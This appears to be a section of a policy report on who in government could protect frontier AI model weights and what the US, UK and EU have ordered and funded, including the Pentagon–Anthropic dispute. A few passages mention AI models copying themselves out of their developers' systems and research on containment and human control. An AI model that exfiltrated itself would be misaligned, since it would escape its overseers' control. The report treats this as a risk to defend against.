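| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Strong on testing models; small staff | Some | Little money; no large site | Probably the best of the US agencies |
| CISA | Mostly advisory | Strong on ordinary networks | Good | Offers services; doesn't host | Fair |
| Energy Department laboratories | Can own sites and clear staff | Strong on computing and guarded buildings | Good | The best host | Largely untested |
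| DCSA | Can vet for classified work | Strong on vetting, not on AI | Good | Carries out checks | Mixed |
| MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory | Only through their sponsors | Strong | Good, through their sponsors | Can test and build prototypes | Fairly good |
| RAND and the SL5 Task Force | None | Strong on standards | Limited | Neither | Good |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Its members' own experts | Little | Members' fees | High among members |
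| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Strong on testing models | Some | Can fund research | Good |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Mostly advisory | Excellent | Excellent | Can lend specialists | Fairly good |
| UK ARIA | Can fund research; sets no rules | Strong, through the teams it pays | Little | Pays but doesn't host | Largely untested |

Companies tend to be most wary of the agencies that know the most about espionage, and the bodies they trust most tend to lack classified information or money. Partnerships could solve some of this. For example, the NSA could design a simulated attack, CAISI could arrange it, and a MITRE team with security clearances could carry it out.

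### Who could lead on each defence

Nevo's essay assigns most of the defences to particular agencies. The table largely keeps those assignments but gives CAISI and the Energy Department larger roles because they are outside the Pentagon.

| Defence | Plausible lead | Main partners | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter access and fewer copies | The developers | CISA and CAISI, for guidance | Lost research time |
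| A common security standard | CAISI | SL5 Task Force, RAND, UK agencies | CAISI can't enforce it |
| Confidential computing and the secure weight module | DARPA | Chipmakers, NSF | Chipmakers' secrecy |
| Tamper protection and emission control | Lincoln Laboratory | NSA, Energy Department laboratories | Permission to share government technology |
| Verified and rewritten software | DARPA | NSF, ARIA | Maintaining the tools afterwards |
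| Detecting poisoned data | NSF | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | Publishing without helping attackers |
| Finding tampered components | The Commerce Department's export-control bureau | Chipmakers, Energy Department laboratories | Foreign suppliers |
| Encrypted links between sites | NSA | UK National Cyber Security Centre | Secret test methods |
| Staff vetting | DCSA | FBI, CISA | Employment and privacy law |
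| Warnings about spies | NSA's AI Security Center | FBI, an industry sharing centre | Protecting the sources |
| Attack tests | NSA, through CAISI | MITRE, military cyber units | The NSA's other interests |
| Pilot and full secure sites | Department of Energy | CAISI, the developers | Too few willing tenants |

Nevo also wants the CIA to help lead the attack tests. That would need careful legal advice because American law bars the CIA from internal security work, though a company could presumably consent to a test. The FBI already handles domestic counterintelligence and seems a safer partner when a test involves employees.

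A developer shouldn't have to negotiate with ten agencies. CAISI could act as the single point of contact, with a written record of who gets access to what. It would need more staff for this, and some of them would have to come from agencies that are reluctant to lose them.

### When the tester also wants the model

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency had a leading role in the government's new voluntary testing programme at the time. Kosiba did not say which companies were participating, and he promised that people would check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law.

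The NSA could use a model without holding a copy of its weights. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the agency might use a service the company hosts, or run the model in an environment the government controls. A hosted service leaves the weights with the developer, but the developer might then see what the NSA asks. That gives the NSA a reason to prefer its own environment for secret work, but running the model there could create another copy to guard.

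Extra copies add up quickly. Suppose each place that holds the weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing them in a year. If the developer and three agencies each hold a copy, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8 per cent.

The percentages are invented, and a good government site may be safer than the developer's own. But a programme to protect weights shouldn't copy them without a strong reason.

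The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, which gives it a reason to keep some software flaws secret. If it finds a flaw in server software that both an American developer and a Chinese ministry use, it can report the flaw or keep it secret and exploit it. The US government has a process for making these decisions, but it weighs intelligence value as well as safety. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using a hacking tool stolen from the NSA. The agency had kept the underlying flaw secret for years before the theft.

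Even so, keeping the NSA out would be a mistake, because hardly anyone else can imitate a state attacker realistically. A written agreement could reduce the risk by requiring the testers to report every flaw to the developer first and forbidding them from passing what they learn to colleagues who collect intelligence. The testers could also try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights, which would show whether theft was possible without giving anyone the real ones.

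### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Claude, the company's model.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models aren't reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI* recounts that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to accept unrestricted use. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the president told federal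 agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon soon afterwards.

The Pentagon argues that soldiers can't depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. As evidence, the government told the court that Claude wouldn't answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC in November that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). There is also a reasonable democratic argument that elected officials,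 not a private company, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its contract terms and public statements. The Pentagon could have bought another model instead. Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties supported the company in an October court filing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the decision was justified only after it was made, since Hegseth signed the formal finding four days after announcing the result. They also warned that developers would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted.

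The Pentagon had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. She found that the Pentagon had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

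Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Steptoe explains that the California judge read the first law as requiring a hostile motive, which Anthropic didn't have. The majority in Washington read the second law as covering an unreliable product whatever its maker's intentions, while the dissenting judge thought it also required malice. The Washington court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments, so the two rulings differ on free speech.

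For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its own systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

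The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about protecting its weights. But the NSA, DARPA and the DCSA all belong to the Pentagon, and DARPA answers to Michael's office. If Anthropic had relied on them for staff vetting, attack tests and secure buildings, it would have had much more to lose by refusing Hegseth's demand.

On the government's side, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that parts of the agency could no longer use Anthropic's most capable model for cyber work. But The Decoder still counted Anthropic among CAISI's five partners in May, two months after the Pentagon's designation, which suggests that a civilian agency can keep working with a company while the military is in a dispute with it.

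The Washington ruling also shows a conflict over who should control a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges still saw a risk in the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A developer's power to fix or withdraw a model is one of the safeguards lost when someone steals the weights, but for the Pentagon, the same power made Anthropic a less reliable supplier. If a military wants a copy that nobody else can change or switch off, the developer has to give up the ability to recall it.

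### Control as the price of help

An agency that provides security can gain control over a company without asking for it. If the agency owns the secure site, it decides who may enter, and if it grants the researchers' clearances, it can withdraw them. If a developer trains its best model in a government building and then refuses a request from the military, officials could stop its work without a new law.

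Moving the programme out of the Pentagon reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts saw the order as a precaution against Chinese access, while others complained that the process was opaque. Placing the programme in the Department of Energy would not have protected it in February either, because the president's instruction that month covered all federal agencies.

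Some companies can afford to resist government pressure. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the $47 billion in annualised revenue it reported in May. But Hegseth had also ordered military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which could have cost it far more than the contract. A young company with one large government customer would probably have given in.

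Some government control may be desirable. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the public has a good claim to a say in how its owner guards and uses it. The government should seek that control openly, through laws that apply to every developer and that courts can review. If it instead used a building lease or a security clearance as leverage in unrelated disputes, companies would be less willing to accept help, and their weights would be less safe.

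Congress could write several protections into the programme:

- The agency that provides security could not be the one that buys the company's models.
- The developer would keep ownership of its weights, and could leave a government site after a fixed notice period.
- Officials could withdraw help or clearances only for security reasons, with a quick appeal to someone outside the agency.
- The agency would report to Congress on every copy of the weights in government hands.

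The notice period would be hard to set. A developer might need a year to move a frontier model to another secure site, but the government can't let a company stay that long after a spy is discovered on its staff. A reasonable compromise might be to remove the suspect immediately and let the company's other work continue.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Belfield points out that it contributed to Cold War panics over supposed Soviet leads in bombers and missiles, because too few people could check the claims. He recommends protection for whistleblowers and strong oversight by Congress and the courts. These safeguards would also help if officials exaggerated the threat to AI companies to get a larger budget.

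### Sharing the work with allies

The most ambitious allied proposal is Belfield's US-led public-private partnership. The United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would build a shared computing cluster and train frontier models there. The partners would agree on a structure, order the next generation of chips in advance, and then train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would expand the cluster, gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects, and eventually seek agreements with rival states.

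The cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard it. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the other governments. Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contributed money and got different levels of access in return. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a national project run by the US government alone. The partnership comes first on five of his seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, and last on feasibility. On security, the national project comes first and the partnership second, so by his ranking anyone who cares only about stopping theft should prefer the national project. The case for including allies depends on other benefits, such as shared costs and a lower risk that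 one government misuses the technology. The rankings are his judgements, and he says the field has reached no consensus.

More partners also mean more people who could betray the project. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. But several other atomic spies were American, so excluding allies would not have kept the secrets safe.

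The financial argument has weakened since Belfield wrote in 2024. He expected frontier clusters to become too expensive for almost any company, but the four technology companies' plans to invest about $725 billion in 2026 suggest that private firms can fund more than he thought. Allies may also be more reluctant to pay for a cluster they don't control. Anthropic's sudden switch-off of its two models in June reportedly renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology. An ally would want a written guarantee of access before contributing billions.

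Smaller arrangements look more practical. Gekker and colleagues suggest joint working groups on security standards, agreements to share intelligence on threats to AI, and eventually treaties with ways to check compliance. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already exchange very sensitive intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so the working groups and intelligence sharing wouldn't need new institutions. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could also accept each other's test results, so developers wouldn't have to give both the same access.

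Cooperation becomes much more urgent if developers run their best models in allied countries. An American agency can't send guards into a data centre in Norway or arrest a technician there. The local police and security services would have to do both, and they would need to know beforehand what the data centre holds and who might try to steal it.

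## What have governments ordered and funded so far?

By December 2026, the US government had issued several orders about protecting frontier AI models, but none of the public budgets described below had a line item specifically for protecting developers' weights. The closest was up to $10 million for CAISI, which mostly tests what models can do. Britain funds general research on AI security, and the European Union requires developers to protect their weights at their own expense. Intelligence agencies may already be secretly spending money on the problem, since much of their budget is classified.

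### Orders from the White House

An early American measure on weights came in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how those weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and none of his later orders described here restores the reporting requirement.

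The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a more cooperative approach, recommending that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also proposed technical standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use, and a centre for sharing information about threats to AI. The plan sets priorities for agencies but can't fund them.

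*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, followed on 2 June 2026. It opens by making it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it never mentions weights. Most of its instructions are about using AI to find and repair flaws in government systems and in critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities.

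The part of the order closest to weight security is a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The access would come with rules on cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality. These should protect a model while officials are using it, but they don't help a developer guard its own servers. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create a compulsory licence for new models.

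In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Joe O'Brien argued that the NSA should also consider models that companies never plan to release. The 30-day window comes before a developer shares its model with outsiders, so it might never apply to a company that keeps its best model in house.

The order provides no money for any of this, so agencies have to use existing appropriations. The only expense it assigns is the cost of its own publication, which the Pentagon pays. The president also gave budget officials 30 days to determine whether existing federal grants could fund people developing AI tools that detect software flaws. AI developers could use such tools to secure their own networks, which might indirectly help protect model weights.

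The lack of new money may also limit the rest of the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury has to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for it.

Three days after the order, the president signed a much more relevant document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, or until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

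- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which specialists attack AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone"
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This list covers much of the work that is hardest for companies to do or buy, and the phrase about joint research is close to the economic argument for public funding. However, every item is optional. An agency could meet the deadline by sharing a few warnings and holding one exercise, without paying for any research. The memorandum sets no funding amount and, like the executive order, depends on available appropriations. It also doesn't require agencies to announce the partnerships, so the public may never learn how far they got.

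Under another paragraph, White House officials had 90 days to draw up a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities and a test range. These would serve the government's own users, but if Congress paid for them, engineers could still learn a lot about building to SL5, much as they would from the pilot site in Nevo's proposal.

Press coverage of the memorandum focused on the FBI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had orders to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. In the memorandum, the purpose of those relationships is to get the best models to national security staff quickly. The president addressed the memorandum to the FBI's director, among others, but the paragraph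 on protecting models doesn't name the bureau. The FBI may well take part in protecting them anyway.

The most recent White House measure is a voluntary accord that the president signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors could check how well a company guards its weights, which would provide better evidence than is available now. However, nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it provides no public money.

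### What the law already requires

Unlike the White House, Congress has set some requirements that will bind companies. They are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to put the framework's rules into its contracts. The section explicitly covers model weights. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and the strictest rules should be similar to those for the government's national security systems. Section 1627 of the Senate's earlier bill covered the same subject.

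The rules apply only to systems the Pentagon acquires from companies that have an agreement with it. As with other purchasing conditions, a developer could leave its unreleased models less protected or turn down military work. The rules may cover few of Anthropic's weights, because the Pentagon has been removing the company from its systems.

Section 1513 provides no money, but it requires the Pentagon to identify the resources its framework needs and ways to pay for them. This work could produce the first official estimate of what very strong protection for weights costs. The Pentagon must also consider whether the rules would slow AI development too much. It was due to give Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026.

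Contractors would pay at first, but they might recover some of the cost through higher prices. Public money could then pay for weight security without appearing as a separate item.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The agency has to identify weaknesses in advanced AI and work out which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a foreign rival most. It may work with companies that volunteer, and may lend them computing resources. The section sets no deadline or budget, and companies don't have to follow the guidance. Still, good guidance from people who know how states steal secrets could help developers a lot and cost the government little.

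Other sections of the act affect weights less. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security, which must cover poisoned data, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access. The act also stops the Pentagon from closing certain red teams without formally justifying the closure to Congress. Those teams test military systems, but developers need the same skills.

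California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less strict than Section 1513 but applies more widely, because it covers large frontier developers whether or not they sell to the military. It requires them to publish a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights. It doesn't set a particular level of security, and the companies pay for compliance themselves.

### What Congress has paid for

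The clearest relevant appropriation is small. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. Congress did not reserve any of this money for weight security.

CAISI can spend some of this money on protecting weights, since its agreements with developers already cover research on AI security. But the same budget has to pay for testing new models from five companies. If CAISI spent a tenth of the $10 million on weight security, that would be $1 million a year, compared with $200 million a year for the illustrative research programme in the earlier section on costs.

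NIST has committed a larger sum to AI work that isn't meant to protect model weights. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two centres that MITRE would run, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights*. The infrastructure centre might develop tools that AI companies could use.

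Spending by the NSA's AI Security Center is harder to judge. The center is required by law to write guidance and by presidential order to form partnerships, so some of its staff presumably work on protecting AI companies. Their salaries are in effect public spending on this problem, but neither the amount nor the share that goes to protecting weights is public. The same applies to any help the FBI gives to developers who think a spy has joined their staff.

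### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The president's fiscal 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). (NIST's starting figure is slightly higher than the $10 million in the appropriation, perhaps because it counts other funds.) The stated purposes are faster innovation, wider use of American AI abroad and dominance over foreign competitors. Even if CAISI spent the full $28 million a year on weight security for three years, the total would be $84 million, about a seventh of the $600 million research programme.

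The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House bill would provide slightly less, $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. CAISI depends on NIST for much of its technical help, so it could lose colleagues it relies on even if its own funding rises.

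The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST, with no separate figure for CAISI. This is more than the House figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Senate total may include programmes that the House figure leaves out. The committee also proposes $414.2 million for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and $11.5 billion for the FBI, whose work includes foreign counterintelligence. Either agency could help protect developers, but the committee's summary doesn't earmark any money for that purpose.

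A Senate homeland security bill would give CISA about $2.68 billion, including at least $5 million for AI-enabled attack tests and automated security checks at civilian agencies, MeriTalk reported. AI developers would not receive this help, but if the tests worked well, CISA might be able to offer similar ones to AI companies later.

All these figures are still proposals. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing spending bills on 12 November. Its draft defence bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), which covers the NSA and DARPA, is dated 15 November and was awaiting the committee's vote. An AI security programme of a few million dollars would be easy to miss in a defence budget of hundreds of billions.

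Separately, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, *S. 4784* (2026), and its House counterpart both left committee on 15 June. Early text from the House Armed Services Committee included a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Reports of stolen or exposed weights would make it easier to decide how much protection is worth buying, though a reporting programme doesn't fund it.

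By 1 December, the most active debate over the defence bill was about chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan effort to add stricter export controls, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them. Export controls could make stolen weights less useful, but they would help least against an intelligence service, which may need only enough chips to run the model for a few hundred analysts.

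### Bills on CAISI's budget

Two proposals would authorise much more money for CAISI than it gets now. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to make the centre permanent in law and give it $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, a total of $120 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, said his own bill's figure was too low. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

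The higher figure also appears in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is more than the $84 million that IFP considers the minimum for CAISI, but the money would have to cover everything from measuring AI progress to writing voluntary security standards, and a later Congress could appropriate much less.

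A less noticed part of the draft may be more useful for protecting weights. It would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, evaluate the security measures that protect them. An independent review could replace some of the guesswork about how secure developers are, provided they give the investigators access. The draft would also pay maintainers of widely used open-source software to fix security problems, which would help AI companies that use it.

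The draft was never a strong basis for budgeting, because it was published for comment before the formal introduction of a bill. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, which could remove parts of laws like California's SB 53. Congress might therefore create a federal review of weight security while ending a state reporting duty.

### Bills on security and testing

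The FRONTIER Act has got further, since Trahan and Obernolte have formally introduced it, but its contents are changing. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Those audits could reveal weak containment, but the reported changes don't include money to fix it.

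Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have a bill, S. 5601, introduced on 29 September, that deals directly with weights. It would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The Vanguard USA (2026) explains that contractors would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights. They would have to renew this information at least every 90 days and report the most serious security risks within 72 hours.

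The bill could tell the Pentagon a great deal about its suppliers' security, but information alone wouldn't strengthen weak defences, and the bill wouldn't help anyone pay for improvements. Collecting this information in one place would also give foreign spies another target. The bill was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee when The Vanguard USA described it in October.

Another Senate bill on military AI, S. 4656, treats the theft or exfiltration of weights as an incident in its own right. Its definition also covers some cases in which a model acts autonomously. This is sensible, because a contractor might otherwise argue that a model copying itself out was a software fault rather than a theft.

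Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them. It wouldn't prevent someone from copying the weights themselves, though companies might use some of the same monitoring for both problems. The bill went to the House Science Committee, and MeriTalk's account mentions no funding.

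The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make government testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. MeriTalk reports that the bill went to two House committees. The bill addresses what a model can do, so its effect on weight security would depend on whether the NSA needs its own copy of the weights.

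Any of these bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The House committee's unanimous vote for CAISI's $20 million a year is good evidence of political support, but it would not bind a new House.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Their majorities give them control of committees and most subpoenas, but a Republican president can still veto their bills.

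Democrats have mostly announced plans for investigations. They want to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, the administration's decisions on chip exports, and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Representative Ro Khanna asked five companies in September about attempts to steal their weights, and he could have more power to get answers if the House renews its committee on competition with China. Lau and colleagues describe no plan to fund weight security.

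Democrats haven't decided who would lead this work in Congress either. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, did not rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep their authority. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to help Congress respond to AI incidents. Caucuses can't approve spending, but this one could help a funding proposal win support in both parties.

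### Britain

Britain has committed substantial funding to AI security, though mainly for understanding and controlling models. The AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, far more than CAISI's.

The institute also gives grants. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, and its Alignment Project started in 2025 with £15 million from the government and outside partners for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Neither fund focuses mainly on weight theft, but both support research on keeping models under human control, some of which could reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside computers.

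ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is more relevant to the software around the weights. It funds mathematical tools that could prove whether an AI system will stay within set limits, and engineers might use similar tools to verify data caps and key servers. ARIA did not create the programme for this purpose, but a modest extra grant to adapt the tools could be good value.

The British government has also published a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity. Under the code, developers should identify and protect their important assets, including models, and secure their supply chains. A company that follows it would probably be safer from ordinary criminals. The code doesn't set out defences against a determined intelligence service or provide funding for them.

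### The European Union

The EU imposes the clearest legal duty to protect weights. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the most capable ones, to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025. The act gives the European Commission power to enforce it from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

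The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits companies to a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The detailed measures include a register of where the company stores weights, encryption, limited access, staff checks and outside red-teaming. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same goal. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

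Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign are still legally required to show regulators in some other way that their security is adequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The EU doesn't pay companies to meet these requirements. It hopes to raise €20 billion for very large AI computing sites, called gigafactories, but that money is mainly for computing power. The EU has therefore relied on a mandate, which seemed the better option for known defences, and left most of the research needed for SL5 to others. If the gigafactories ever train frontier models, governments will have to decide how much of the construction budget to spend on security.

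### Orders, proposals and money side by side

Sums are for the whole measure, and "none stated" means that its text or published descriptions give no figure.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Sum | Relevance to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Policy plan | None | Recommends helping developers resist hackers and insiders |
| Executive Order 14409 | Order | None | Indirect; mostly about software flaws and access to models |
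| NSPM-11 | Order | None | Direct; security partnerships and possible joint research |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | None | Auditors might check weight security |
| Defence act 2026, Section 1513 | Law | None stated | Direct, but only for AI the Pentagon acquires |
| Defence act 2026, Section 6601 | Law | None stated | Direct; NSA guidance against theft by states |
| California's SB 53 | Law | None for developers | Direct; developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights |
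| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Money provided | Up to $10 million | General AI work; nothing reserved for weights |
| NIST's two MITRE centres | Money committed | $20 million | Slight |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 request | Proposed sum | $28 million | General AI work |
| CISA, Senate fiscal 2027 bill | Proposed sum | $2.68 billion, with at least $5 million for AI-enabled tests | Slight; protects civilian agencies |
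| House bill on CAISI | Approved by committee | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | General AI work |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027 to 2029 | Includes a review of weight security |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; under revision | None stated | Incident reports and audits |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Sent to committee | None stated | Covers distillation, not theft of weights |
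| S. 5601 | Sent to committee | None stated | Direct; Pentagon suppliers would report their safeguards |
| American AI Security Act | Sent to committee | None stated | Indirect; the NSA would test models before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Money provided | About £66 million a year | General; some research on controlling models |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Money committed | £59 million | Indirect; tools for proving systems safe |
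| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code | None for developers | Direct; companies must protect weights and pay for it |

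## What do earlier security programmes show, and how could success be measured?

Governments have often paid to protect dangerous things, or ordered companies to do it. The money has improved security, especially where officials could count what they were guarding and inspect the work. But security at one of America's best-protected nuclear sites failed partly because nobody had repaired a camera, and American intelligence agencies have lost some of their most dangerous files. Nobody can count the thefts a programme has prevented, so a programme to protect model weights would have to rely on indirect measures of success. Realistic attack exercises are probably the best of these, provided that someone outside the company sees the results.

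### Paying for a rival's locks

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy them, which became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The United States paid to secure another country's weapons because it would have suffered if they were stolen, and the main argument for helping AI companies protect their weights is the same.

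Nikitin and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, put the cost of this and related programmes at around $1.65 billion in fiscal 2013. By January 2013, the Pentagon's part had helped deactivate 7,613 warheads and 910 intercontinental missiles. DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the work, reports in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* that Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus had all given up their nuclear weapons by November 1996. Promises of American help were one reason they agreed.

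Guarding nuclear material resembles weight security more closely than destroying missiles does. The Department of Energy worked in two stages. Rapid upgrades took six to twelve months and included bricked-up windows, stronger doors and a two-person rule. Comprehensive upgrades usually took another 18 to 24 months and added motion sensors, alarm stations and computerised inventories. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the energy and defence departments had spent over $2.2 billion securing materials and warheads by the end of fiscal 2006.

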